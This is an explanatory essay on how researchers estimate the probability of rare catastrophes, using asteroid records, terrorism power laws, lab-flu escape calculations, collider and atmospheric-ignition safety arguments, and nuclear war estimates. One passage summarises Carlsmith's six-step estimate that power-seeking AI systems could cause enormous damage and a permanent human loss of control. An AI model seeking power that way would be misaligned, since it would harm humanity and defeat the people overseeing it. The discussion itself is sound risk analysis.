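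The asteroid that made the Chicxulub crater 66 million years ago was about that size. The pattern may overstate the rate by a factor of a few, or some craters may be hidden on the sea floor. Either way, the pattern is extended only a short distance, and astronomers can check the result by counting asteroids.

Those counts have also changed the estimate. The long-run frequency implies a chance of about 1 in 5,000 that a body over 1 km wide will hit the Earth in any century. Astronomers have now tracked about 95% of these bodies, and ÓhÉigeartaigh quotes an estimate of 1 in 120,000 for the coming century. That is close to the risk expected if only the untracked 5% still threatened us.

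The number of people an impact would kill is much less certain. Ord thinks a 10 km asteroid would carry a high risk of extinction, while Salotti thinks that some populations would survive. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite research suggesting that a 1 km impact would fall short of a global catastrophe, whereas Baum suggests treating any asteroid over 100 metres as potentially catastrophic worldwide.

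Volcanic records are harder to interpret. One study estimates that eruptions of at least 1,000 cubic kilometres happen once every 1.1 million years, while another estimates once every 17,000 years. At the higher rate, humanity would have lived through about a dozen of them, which would mean that they don't usually cause extinction.

Terrorism has a much longer list of events, but it supports a much weaker extrapolation. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, analysed 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007. They wanted to know whether the attack on New York on 11 September 2001, which killed nearly six times as many people as the next largest, was a freak event. About 8.3% of recent attacks had killed at least ten people. Above that size, the deaths fit a power law, in which the chance of an event larger than x falls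 as a fixed power of x:

chance that an attack kills at least x people = 0.083 × (x ÷ 10)^(−1.4)

An attack that kills ten times as many people is about 25 times rarer. Extending this pattern to 8 billion deaths gives a chance of extinction of about 1 in 35 trillion per attack. At 2,000 deadly attacks a year, or 100,000 over fifty years, the total chance would be about three in a billion, which matches titotal's figure.

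Clauset and Woodard did not make that calculation. They estimated that an attack as large as the one on New York had an 11–35% chance of happening during the period they studied, and they forecast only the following decade. The 11% estimate comes from a log-normal curve, a different formula that fits the data about as well but bends downward for very large attacks. A third curve that also bends downward gives 19%. The curves give broadly similar answers up to about 3,000 deaths, but we can't tell from the data which is right, and there are no data between 3,000 deaths and 8 billion.

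titotal warns that a very slight downward bend would make extinction at least 1,000 times less likely. If the power in the formula changed from −1.4 to −1.9 above 3,000 deaths, for instance, the answer would fall by a factor of about 1,600.

The slope has also varied over time. titotal reports a range that corresponds to powers between −0.5 and −2 in the formula. If everything else stays the same, −2 gives about a one in 77 trillion chance of extinction over fifty years, while −0.5 gives 25%. The 25% is not credible, because the same curve would predict about 26 attacks that each kill at least a million people. But the formula is no basis for an estimate if slopes fitted to real attacks can produce both numbers.

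Clauset and Woodard also assume that the size of each attack is independent of the others and that the underlying pattern stays the same. In *Editorial*, Paddock (2013) reports that other statisticians questioned this assumption and the choice of curve. Clauset and Woodard themselves write that relying on the assumption over very long periods would be foolish. The number of deadly attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

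The main problem, which an even longer record wouldn't solve, is that killing everyone requires different weapons from killing a thousand people. A 10 km asteroid does far more damage than a 1 km one, but in much the same way, and scientists can calculate how much energy it releases. Most terrorists in the data used bombs, guns or fire, none of which could kill everyone. A disease might, but chemical and biological attacks have been rare at every size, so the curve mostly describes attacks with weapons that couldn't cause extinction. Piers Millett and Snyder-Beattie have applied a power law to deaths from biological attacks, which involve a more relevant kind of weapon but provide far fewer cases.

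Researchers have the same trouble with other hazards. Beard and colleagues describe two attempts to estimate the chance of another solar storm like the one that disrupted telegraphs in 1859. The researcher who made one of the estimates compared the results and could say only that the probability was "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely".

Titotal doubts that AI has caused enough deaths to fit a trend. If someone fitted one anyway, it would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe today's AI systems, and the people who worry about extinction mostly worry about systems that nobody has built yet.

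## Why multiplying steps gives answers millions of times apart

When a disaster has never happened, researchers often divide it into steps, estimate how likely each step is, and multiply. The steps can be easier to judge than the whole, because some of them have happened before. But errors in the steps multiply too. This method produced both of the laboratory flu estimates that Beard and colleagues found to be more than ten million times apart.

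### Chains and fault trees

If a disaster requires A, then B, then C, its probability is

P(A) × P(B if A has happened) × P(C if A and B have happened)

As in the famine example, B may be much likelier once A has happened.

A chain describes one route to disaster, while a fault tree can include several. Suppose a virus can leave a laboratory if a worker catches it or if somebody posts a live sample in the belief that it is dead. Either is enough, so an "or" joins them. If the yearly chances are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 500, and the two are independent, the chance of at least one is

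1 − (0.999 × 0.998) ≈ 0.3%

A pandemic also requires the virus to spread, so the chance of an escape must be multiplied by the chance that an escaped virus causes a pandemic. If one escape in ten does, the yearly risk of a pandemic is 0.03%. An estimate will be too high if it leaves out a required step like this one, and too low if it leaves out another way the pandemic could start.

In 2008, Hellman estimated the annual probability of a Cuba-style crisis ending in full-scale nuclear war by multiplying four probabilities. He put the chance of an event that could start such a crisis at 6% a year, and the chance that the event would do so at one in three. He gave a 10–50% chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in the crisis, and another 10–50% chance that this would lead to full-scale war. The product is between 0.02% and 0.5% a year. The first two numbers came from a handful of Cold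 War incidents, but no crisis has ever reached the last step.

In 2013, Barrett and colleagues built a fault tree for a different route, in which American or Russian leaders mistake a false alarm for an attack and launch their missiles. The tree combines the rate of false alarms with the chance of a crisis between the two countries and the chance that leaders would respond to an alarm by launching. Leaders have never launched in response to a false alarm, so the record gives only a rough upper limit on that last chance.

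### Two estimates for laboratory-made flu

In 2012 two groups of virologists published experiments in which they altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus MC in Rotterdam led one of the groups. In 2014 the United States paused new funding for such work. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) supported the pause and used a calculation to show how officials might assess the risk.

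Lipsitch and Inglesby started with American accident reports from 2004 to 2010. Workers in laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest grade of containment, had caught four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years (one laboratory-year is one laboratory working for one year). Lipsitch and Inglesby called the resulting rate, about 0.2% per laboratory-year, a minimum because the 2,044 years also included laboratories at other levels. They then estimated a 5–60% chance that a worker infected with a transmissible flu virus would start a global outbreak. Multiplying the two gave a 0.01–0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year.

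Records from a US government institute led to a higher estimate. Its staff caught three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about one a year for every 100 full-time workers. Assuming the same chance of spread, the risk of starting a pandemic was 0.05–0.6% a year for each full-time worker.

Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated that such a pandemic would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. The 2 million looks like a mistake, because they assumed that at least 24% of 7 billion people would catch the virus and at least 1% of those would die, which comes to 17 million. The 17 million also fits their low estimate of 2,000 expected deaths per laboratory-year. Even 1.4 billion deaths would be a global catastrophe rather than extinction, so estimating the probability of extinction would take at least one more step.

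Fouchier replied in January 2015 in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He used the same two steps, infection and spread, but adjusted both for his own laboratory's precautions. He concluded that a worker there would catch the virus and pass it on less than once every 33 billion years. The table breaks down the difference between his estimate and the earlier estimate of 0.01–0.1% per laboratory-year.

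| Fouchier's change | Divides the risk by | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Counting only infections with viruses, of which there were none | 4 | Accident reports, treating none as fewer than one |
| Counting the 10 people in his laboratory instead of the average 34 | 3.4 | Accident reports |
| Sealed cabinets, protective equipment, training and working in pairs | 10 | Assumption |
| Vaccinating staff | 2.9 | Flu vaccine about 65% effective in healthy adults |
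| Giving antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | Drug about 80% effective |
| Infected staff giving off less virus, thanks to the vaccine and drugs | 100 | Assumption informed by earlier studies |
| Quarantine | 100 | At most one contact instead of about 100 |
| A virus adapted to ferrets spreading less well in people | 2 | Assumption informed by ferret experiments |
| All eight changes | about 40 million | |

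The first five changes make infection about 2,000 times less likely, and the last three make spread 20,000 times less likely. Without the two largest changes, each a factor of 100, the estimates would differ by a factor of about 4,000 instead of 40 million.

### Which factors hold up

Lipsitch and Inglesby, in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, disputed nearly every row. Fouchier had left bacterial infections out of his count of accidents but still counted the years worked by laboratories that handled bacteria. He had also taken zero infections in 2,044 laboratory-years to mean that the rate was below 1 in 2,044. When nothing has happened in n years, the usual 95% upper limit on the yearly rate is 3 ÷ n. Here that is about 0.15% per laboratory-year, only slightly below the original 0.2%. Excluding the years from laboratories that handled bacteria would make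 n smaller and raise the limit.

They thought Fouchier had partly counted vaccines and drugs twice, because many of the workers in the accident records had already been protected in the same way. They called his factor of 10 for safer equipment "arbitrary", though they agreed that the estimate should make some allowance for better laboratories. They suggested that treatment would make an infected worker 5 to 8 times less infectious, instead of 100 times.

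Their most damaging objection is that both factors of 100 depend on somebody noticing the infection in time. Suppose staff notice 99 exposures out of 100, and drugs and quarantine then make spread 10,000 times less likely but do nothing for the exposure that nobody notices. The chance of spread, as a share of what it would be without these measures, is

(0.99 × 1/10,000) + (0.01 × 1) ≈ 1%

The measures therefore reduce the risk by a factor of about 100, not 10,000. If staff miss one exposure in ten, the factor is only ten. Missed exposures are a serious possibility, because a review of laboratory infections quoted by Lipsitch and Inglesby found that investigators could not identify a direct cause in most cases.

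Fouchier's chain also leaves out some ways a virus could escape. In three recent incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff had taken dangerous material out of containment because they mistakenly thought it was harmless. Sealed cabinets and vaccinated staff in one laboratory can't protect workers in the laboratory that receives the sample. Fouchier's total is so small that a missing route like this would dominate it even if it caused a pandemic only once in ten million years.

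In his April 2015 *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"*, Fouchier granted that his factor of 10 needed more analysis, that vaccines were not readily available for some strains, and that biosafety measures can't stop someone from stealing a virus. He didn't recalculate the total.

Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate has weaknesses too. It applies to an ordinary level 3 laboratory, and its range for global spread assumes that a virus adapted to ferrets would also spread well in people. Lipsitch and Inglesby answer that if only a quarter of such viruses were dangerous to people, the risk would still be a quarter of their estimate. They add that such a mismatch between ferrets and people would weaken the case for the experiments, which virologists hoped would help identify the bird viruses that threaten people.

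The safety record so far can't show which infection rate is right. Fouchier notes that a decade of these experiments, in just over a handful of laboratories, had produced no recorded infections. Six laboratories working for ten years would make 60 laboratory-years. The chance of no infections in that time would be about 89% at Lipsitch and Inglesby's rate of 0.2%, and almost 100% at Fouchier's rate.

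### From one laboratory to many

Fouchier's "once every 33 billion years" is easy to misread as a promise of safety for that long. Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time for Escape*, objected to stating risk this way. Fouchier had also said that his laboratory would have an infection less than once in a million years. An event with a one-in-a-million chance each year has a 63% chance of happening at least once in a million years, and it could happen in the first year.

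Klotz preferred to add up the risk from all the laboratories doing such work. If each has a yearly chance P of an infection that reaches the community, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − P)^(laboratories × years)

For 30 laboratories over ten years, this gives a 45% chance at the 0.2% rate from the accident reports, but 0.03% at Fouchier's rate of one in a million. Klotz argued that even 0.03% was too high. If an infection had a 10% chance of causing a pandemic, and the pandemic would kill 140 million people, the expected toll would be 4,200 deaths over the ten years, or 14 per laboratory per year. Klotz wrote that no ethics board would approve a study with 14 potential deaths a year.

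Klotz accepted Fouchier's number for infection but replaced his estimate for spread, about 1 in 100,000, with 10%. Fouchier objected that Klotz gave no reason for the change. With Fouchier's estimate, the expected toll falls from 4,200 deaths to 0.4. Fouchier also thought that 30 laboratories was far too many. Expressing the result in deaths makes its importance clearer, but it doesn't help anyone decide between 10% and 1 in 100,000.

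*Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016), a later study for the US government, measured only how much the risk changes when researchers work on modified viruses instead of wild ones. If they would take the same precautions with both, any factor that affects both risks equally cancels out when we divide one by the other. We could then learn, without knowing how well the safety cabinets work, that modifying a virus doubles the risk. But doubling a 0.1% risk is much worse than doubling a risk of one in 33 billion.

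Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie argued in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (2017) that this method suits laboratory accidents fairly well, because researchers know which events would have to happen and have at least some records of them. Like Ord, they prefer explicit estimates to unstated ones. The flu dispute supports that preference, because anyone can trace the gap between the estimates to particular rows in the table.

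They also proposed adding the price of the risk to the cost of a research grant, for example by making laboratories buy liability insurance. The price would be hard to set. If an insurer charged $1 million per expected death, Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure of 2,000 expected deaths per laboratory-year would mean a premium of $2 billion, while a risk 40 million times smaller would mean a premium of $50.

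### Treating linked steps as independent

In August 2015 Nate Silver, a statistician known for forecasting elections, listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate for president. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each stage and multiplied:

0.5^6 ≈ 2%

Trump won the nomination the next year. This doesn't prove that the 2% forecast was wrong, but the calculation had a flaw visible beforehand. Whatever helps a candidate survive one stage will probably help in the next, so each success should raise the chance of another.

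Suppose that Trump was equally likely to be a strong candidate, with a 90% chance at every stage, or a weak one, with a 10% chance at every stage. Seen from the start, his chance at each stage is 50%, as Silver assumed. But his chance of surviving all six is

(0.5 × 0.9^6) + (0.5 × 0.1^6) ≈ 27%

That is 17 times as high as Silver's product. Anyone who had watched Trump survive five stages would be almost sure he was a strong candidate, and would give him a 90% chance at the sixth. Under the chain rule, the sixth number in the product is that 90%, not the 50% that seemed right at the start.

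Fouchier's two factors of 100 involve the same mistake, since a missed infection defeats both drugs and quarantine. Links between steps can also make a disaster less likely than the simple product implies. For example, an early accident could frighten governments into taking precautions that make later steps less likely.

In 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith used a chain of six steps to estimate the chance that power-seeking AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070.

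| Step, if all the earlier ones have happened | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| People can build capable AI that plans and understands the world well enough to seek power | 65% |
| They have strong reasons to build and use it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to make than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% |
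| Humanity permanently loses control as a result | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| All six | about 5% |

Carlsmith made each probability conditional on the earlier steps, as the chain rule requires. This is hard to do well. To estimate the probability of the fifth step, he had to imagine a world in which AI had already done enormous damage and judge how well people would respond.

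In 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. Small changes to the individual probabilities are enough to double their product. If he had raised each of the first five probabilities by 15%, so that 40% became 46% and 65% became 75%, the total would have passed 10%. Few people could say with confidence whether 40% or 46% was the better guess for any of these steps.

The number of steps can also affect the result. Some people are reluctant to give any step more than a 90% chance, even when it is nearly certain. If they divide an event into ten steps and multiply the chances, the result can't be more than about 35%. Others may list many routes to disaster and give each a few per cent out of caution, which pushes the total up.

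### How the errors add up

Suppose an estimate multiplies six factors, and the best guess for each is one in ten. The errors are independent, with a standard deviation, or typical size, of half an order of magnitude. Each factor then has a 90% chance of being no more than about 6.6 times larger or smaller than the guess.

Some guesses will be too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel. For independent errors, the standard deviation of the product, in orders of magnitude, is

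√6 × 0.5 ≈ 1.22

A 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the middle estimate, which here is a factor of 100 in each direction. The middle estimate is one in a million, so the range runs from one in 100 million to one in 10,000.

Beard and colleagues warn against multiplying all the low ends together and all the high ends together, because all six estimates are unlikely to be extremely wrong in the same direction. Doing so here would give a range of almost ten orders of magnitude instead of four. That wider range would be right only if the errors always moved together, for example because an optimist had guessed all six factors.

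Independent errors of this size can't explain the flu dispute. Two people who each guessed six such factors would get answers more than about 700 times apart only one time in ten, while the flu estimates are 40 million times apart. All eight of Fouchier's changes lowered the estimated risk, as expected when adding precautions that the other calculation had mostly left out. But he described his adjustments as conservative, and several were far larger than the evidence could support.

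### Mean or median

In the six-factor example, the middle estimate of one in a million is the median, so the true value is equally likely to be higher or lower. The mean is much higher than the median because an error that makes the risk 100 times larger raises the average far more than an error that makes it 100 times smaller lowers it.

If the logarithm of each factor follows a bell curve, the factor has what statisticians call a lognormal distribution, and its mean is 1.94 times its median. The means of independent factors multiply, so for all six

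mean ÷ median = 1.94^6 ≈ 53

The mean is therefore about one in 19,000. This is approximate because a lognormal curve allows a few probabilities above 100%. The true value has a 92% chance of being below the mean, so anyone who reports the mean will usually seem to exaggerate. Reporting the median instead leaves out the few cases that contain most of the risk.

Alex Bates based an essay on this difference in 2022 for a competition run by the Future Fund, a charitable foundation that offered prizes for arguments that would change its estimates of AI risk. Bates replaced each single probability in a chain like Carlsmith's with the range of answers from a survey, and combined these into many artificial forecasts. In about a third of the forecasts, the risk of a catastrophe from AI that people couldn't control was below 1%, while in 7.6% it was above 35%. Bates's headline figure was 1.6%, but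 the ordinary mean of the same forecasts was 9.65%.

The 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds. To get it, Bates converted each probability to odds, averaged their logarithms and converted the result back. The geometric mean of a lognormal distribution equals its median, so it gives little weight to a few very high forecasts.

One critic objected that a person who has to act should use the ordinary mean. Suppose a bet pays 80 dollars if you win and costs 20 if you lose, and your chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The ordinary mean is 25%, so you would gain 5 dollars on average. The geometric mean of odds gives about 9%, so you would refuse the bet. The same reasoning applies to an uncertain risk of catastrophe, and it agrees with the rule that a person's credence should be the mean of the risks they consider possible.

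Bates's choice is easier to defend if the spread represents disagreement between people. There are reasonable arguments for using a geometric mean of odds to combine answers to the same question from forecasters who know about equally much. Bates's data came from such people, but the headline claim was about how likely we are to live in a low-risk world. If a third of the answers in a survey are below 1%, that doesn't show there is a one in three chance that we live in a world where the risk is below 1%.

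Multiplying a group's median answers for two steps can also give a very different result from the group's median answer for the whole, as Beard and colleagues note. Suppose three people give the two steps chances of 10% and 90%, 90% and 10%, and 50% and 50%. The median for each step is 50%, which gives a product of 25%. But multiplying each person's own answers gives overall chances of 9%, 9% and 25%, with a median of 9%.

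Bates replied that the spread of results was the main point and that any single average could mislead. For example, trousers made for the average person would have about 1.97 legs. This example shows that the average case may not exist, but it doesn't show that 1.6% is a better estimate of the probability than 9.65%.

The critic also doubted that the spread would be useful without an explanation of its cause. A 10% risk could mean an even chance that the risk is 9.9% or 10.1%, or a one in ten chance that catastrophe is nearly certain and a nine in ten chance that it is nearly impossible. In the second case, a safety measure might be worth far more than in the first if it could change which of the two situations we end up in. Otherwise it might seem pointless, because the outcome is almost settled either way.

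## How far to trust a very small estimate

The error range around a product of six guesses covers mistakes in the guesses, but not the chance that the whole calculation is unsound because it relies on a bad theory, leaves something out or contains an arithmetic error. For a very small estimate, that chance can matter more than the estimate itself.

### The formula for argument error

Suppose a team of scientists reports that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of destroying the world. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance of disaster if the team's argument is sound. To get the overall chance, we also have to allow for argument error, the possibility that the reasoning behind the estimate is wrong. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

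P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the disaster would have a one in a thousand chance of happening if it were. The total is

(1/1,000,000,000 × 0.999) + (1/1,000 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1/1,000,000

That total is a thousand times the team's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Even if the team had called the disaster impossible, the total would still be one in a million.

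The formula gives a weighted average of the team's estimate and what we would believe if the team's argument were flawed, so it pulls very low estimates up and very high ones down. With the same two guesses, an estimate of 10% would hardly change, falling to 9.99%. But someone who thought the argument for a 10% risk had an even chance of being flawed, and who would otherwise put the risk at 0.1%, should settle on about 5%.

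Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers to show that flawed arguments are common. Journals had retracted only about 6 in 100,000, but the researchers estimated that the rate would be between 1 and 10 in 1,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1–2% of the time, even though lives depend on it. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors.

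Most of those statistical errors came from rounding or copying, which would rarely make a deadly experiment look safe. Mistakes that overturn the conclusion are rarer but more likely to conceal a disaster. Combining the rate of all errors with the danger from serious ones will therefore overstate the risk.

Serious mistakes happen, even in physics. Lord Kelvin calculated the Earth's age from its loss of heat and got 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay was heating it. NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

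### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked a small group at Berkeley whether an atomic bomb could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If fusion released enough heat, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe checked the idea and found it incredibly unlikely. According to Bethe's account, which the science writer Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Emil Konopinski then did much more detailed calculations at Los Alamos. Bethe said he was completely certain before the first test, in July 1945, that the air would not ignite.

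The calculations compared the energy that fusion would add to hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. In a 1946 report, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, three of the project's scientists concluded that the losses would always exceed the gains, even when they deliberately exaggerated how readily nitrogen reacts. They still called further work highly desirable, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

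Three in a million was the largest risk of igniting the atmosphere that Compton would accept, though people often quote it as the scientists' estimate of the chance. The number comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. She wrote that he would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million, and that it turned out to be slightly less. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* also reports the number as Compton's limit. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

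Bethe denied that any such probability had existed. He wrote in the 1970s that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that ignition was "simply impossible". He had been more cautious soon after the war, when he told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", according to Time.

"Impossible" means that P(X if A) is zero, so the remaining risk in 1945 depended on how far anyone could trust the calculations. Bethe's own account gives some reason for doubt. In 1942 the same group thought that a bomb might easily ignite liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and later found that this was very difficult. They had got a closely related question wrong, but they had overestimated how easily fusion starts, so correcting the mistake made the atmosphere look safer.

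Bethe also had an argument that relied less on the details of nitrogen. In an article that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* republished in 2020, he compared the material around a bomb with the inside of a star, where nuclear reactions would be more frequent. Even there the reactions are slow: the sun would take several million years to use up its carbon. Physicists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory calculated in 1979 that for a bomb to make the oceans explode, the water would need twenty times as much deuterium as it has, and the bomb would need a yield of 20 million megatons. We can therefore be much more confident than anyone was entitled to be in 1945 that a bomb will not ignite the air or the oceans.

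### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. Its designers at Los Alamos had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. Ord and colleagues explain that the designers understood the relevant physics but left out of their model a lithium-7 reaction that supplied most of the energy. *Experiment in Annihilation*, an early account on the Future of Life Institute's website, puts the expected yield at 4 to 6 megatons and the actual yield at about 14.

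Castle Bravo shows that excellent physicists can leave out something crucial even when they know lives are at stake. It doesn't show how often this happens, because Ord and colleagues chose the test as an example of failure and don't say how many yields the laboratory predicted correctly. We also can't use it to estimate P(X if not A) for the end of the world, because the designers expected an enormous explosion and got one two to four times as large, which is very different from expecting no disaster and getting one.

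### The collider reports

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, some people feared that it might produce strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert ordinary atomic nuclei into more strangelets until they had consumed the Earth. Dar and colleagues put the chance of such a disaster at less than two in a billion for each year of operation.

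The Moon's survival after billions of years of cosmic ray strikes is not enough to show that colliders are safe. A strangelet made by such a strike would be moving fast and might pass through the Moon without reacting, whereas one made in a head-on collision inside a collider could be slow. Dar and colleagues therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Magnetic fields would slow any strangelets these collisions made, new stars would absorb them, and the stars would then explode. Astronomers see too few exploding stars for this to happen often.

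According to Ord and colleagues, the argument has about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%. If there were a real disaster in only one of every 10,000 cases where the argument was flawed, the risk would still be about three in ten million, 150 times the published limit.

Adrian Kent noticed that different versions of the safety papers misstated the probabilities. Five years after RHIC started running, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that its safety case did not account for the observation selection effect. But their corrected limit on the risk, one in a trillion a year, was lower than the original. The argument was flawed but its conclusion was apparently right, so this case raises our estimate of P(not A), the chance that a safety argument is flawed, without giving us any reason to think that P(X if not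 A), the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed, is high.

By the time the Large Hadron Collider was ready at CERN, the main worry was that it might create dangerous black holes. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano concluded in 2008 that there was no significant risk, but published no probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano, speaking in Oxford, mentioned probabilities below 10^−40. Nobody could justify an overall probability that low, because the argument behind it might be wrong. If only one such argument in a million were flawed, and only one flawed argument in a million concealed a disaster, the risk would be 10^−12, which is 10^28 times higher than 10^−40.

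Giddings and Mangano's argument is more reassuring than the number because it doesn't rest on a single assumption. They argued that any black holes would evaporate almost at once. If they didn't evaporate, they would have to lose their electric charge quickly for those made by a collider to be dangerous while those made by cosmic rays were harmless, and current physics suggests they couldn't. If they could, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet, or grow so fast that black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

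If each of these three arguments had an independent 1% chance of failing, all three would fail only one time in a million. They aren't fully independent, because one surprise in the physics of black holes could undermine more than one. Even so, three arguments that rely on different facts are much more reliable than one argument with 30 steps that must all be correct.

Ord and colleagues still thought the Large Hadron Collider needed more study. Suppose we would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running it. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the chance of a disaster that killed everyone would have to be below about 1.5 in ten million. If the safety case has a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below about 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume this without an argument.

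But a physicist could ask why we should think it is above 0.15%. Finding a mistake in a proof that black holes are harmless would remove a reason to feel safe, but it wouldn't give us a reason to expect dangerous ones. The collider's record since then doesn't settle the matter either, because by the 3 ÷ n rule, fifteen safe years would exclude only yearly risks above about 20%.

### When humility inflates the risk

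Guessing a high value for P(X if not A) can make a risk look large only because the forecaster knows little about it. In titotal's Yellowstone example, Ed, an overly modest forecaster, gives a giant eruption within 50 years a 5% chance, about 700 times the scientific estimate of 1 in 14,000. His estimate implies an eruption about once every thousand years, or roughly ten since the last ice age, which he could have recognized as implausible without knowing any geology.

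Ed could make almost the same mistake using the formula, because its result is only as reliable as the number he falls back on if the scientific estimate is wrong. Beard and colleagues note that the geological record is open to interpretation, so suppose he gives the scientific estimate a 1% chance of being badly wrong. Falling back on 5% gives a total of about 0.057%, eight times the scientific estimate, while falling back on 0.1% gives 0.008%, hardly more than the scientific estimate.

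A similar dispute concerns technology for deflecting asteroids, which someone might use to steer one into the Earth. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum called it overconfident to put the chance of such misuse this century below 1 in 10,000. titotal disagrees, because very few people want to kill billions, a mission would need the cooperation of dozens or hundreds of people, and hitting the Earth is harder than missing it. These reasons justify a low estimate, and a general wish to be humble isn't enough to justify a high one. But the reasons aren't independent, because a government that wanted such a weapon could supply both the motive and the staff.

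Humility also can't justify giving every danger the same minimum probability. If we gave each imaginable cause of extinction this century at least a one in a million chance of being the one that kills us, we could list two million causes and their probabilities would add up to at least 200%, which is impossible.

### Six in a trillion

In 2024 Vasco Grilo, a contractor for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters who was writing in a personal capacity, estimated that nuclear war has about a six in a trillion chance of causing human extinction in any year before 2050. Ord's estimate of 0.1% per century is about one in 100,000 a year, 1.7 million times higher, though it also includes catastrophes that leave survivors.

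Grilo combined two calculations. One multiplied the yearly chance that someone uses a nuclear weapon in war, the chance that the world then can't produce enough food, and the chance that the shortage kills everyone:

1.31% × 4.22% × 1/1,000,000 ≈ 553 in a trillion

The other used deaths in past wars. Grilo fitted 111 different curves to the deadliest years and combined the results into a yearly chance of extinction by war of about 0.064 in a trillion. The final estimate is the geometric mean of the two:

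√(553 × 0.064) ≈ 6 in a trillion

One critic asked whether Grilo could make 170 billion independent predictions of this kind and be wrong only once. Grilo answered that a subject's complexity doesn't make every outcome plausible. The human body is complicated, but nobody will grow ten metres tall.

Grilo gave another critic the example of a person taller than the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and argued that the record of human heights shows how unlikely that is. The critic replied that we have better reasons to rule it out than a curve fitted to heights, since muscles couldn't support such a body and nobody lives long enough to grow that much. A curve alone is much less reliable. If men's heights followed a bell curve with a mean of 172 cm and a standard deviation of 8 cm, the chance of a man reaching 242 cm would be about one in a billion billion. Yet several people born since 1980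 are taller than that, because growth disorders can produce heights that the curve practically excludes. Nuclear war could likewise kill people in ways that earlier wars did not.

Grilo also thought it would be surprising if the calculation had missed almost all of the risk. For the XPT superforecasters to be right, it would have to have missed 99.9998%. But when a calculation gives a tiny risk, we should expect it to have missed almost all of the real risk. If a program meant to print random digits prints 200 zeros in a row, the chance of that happening by luck is one in 10^200, so a bug is far more likely.

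A small doubt about which war curve is right can greatly change the estimate. One of the curves, a power law, gives a yearly chance of extinction by war of 0.0122%. Even a one in a million chance that this curve is right would add 122 in a trillion to the yearly risk, about twenty times Grilo's final estimate. Grilo objects that the power law sets no upper limit on deaths. It makes the step from 80 million deaths in a year to 8 billion as likely as the step from 8 billion to 800 billion, which is more people than exist. This is a good reason to distrust the curve, but it hardly justifies being more than 99.9999% sure that the curve is wrong.

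Taking a geometric mean also lowers the result. If Grilo gave the two calculations equal credence, the ordinary mean would be about 277 in a trillion, 47 times higher.

Grilo allowed for argument error, agreeing that a figure of one in 10^20 would be far too confident. The one in a million chance that a food shortage kills everyone was meant to cover unknown dangers. But that number comes from the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years, which gives a one in a million chance of dying out in an average year, and a year in which the world can't feed itself after a nuclear war is not average. Luke Oman, who co-wrote a study of nuclear winter, guessed that the worst case would have a 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone, though that case is more severe than the threshold Grilo used.

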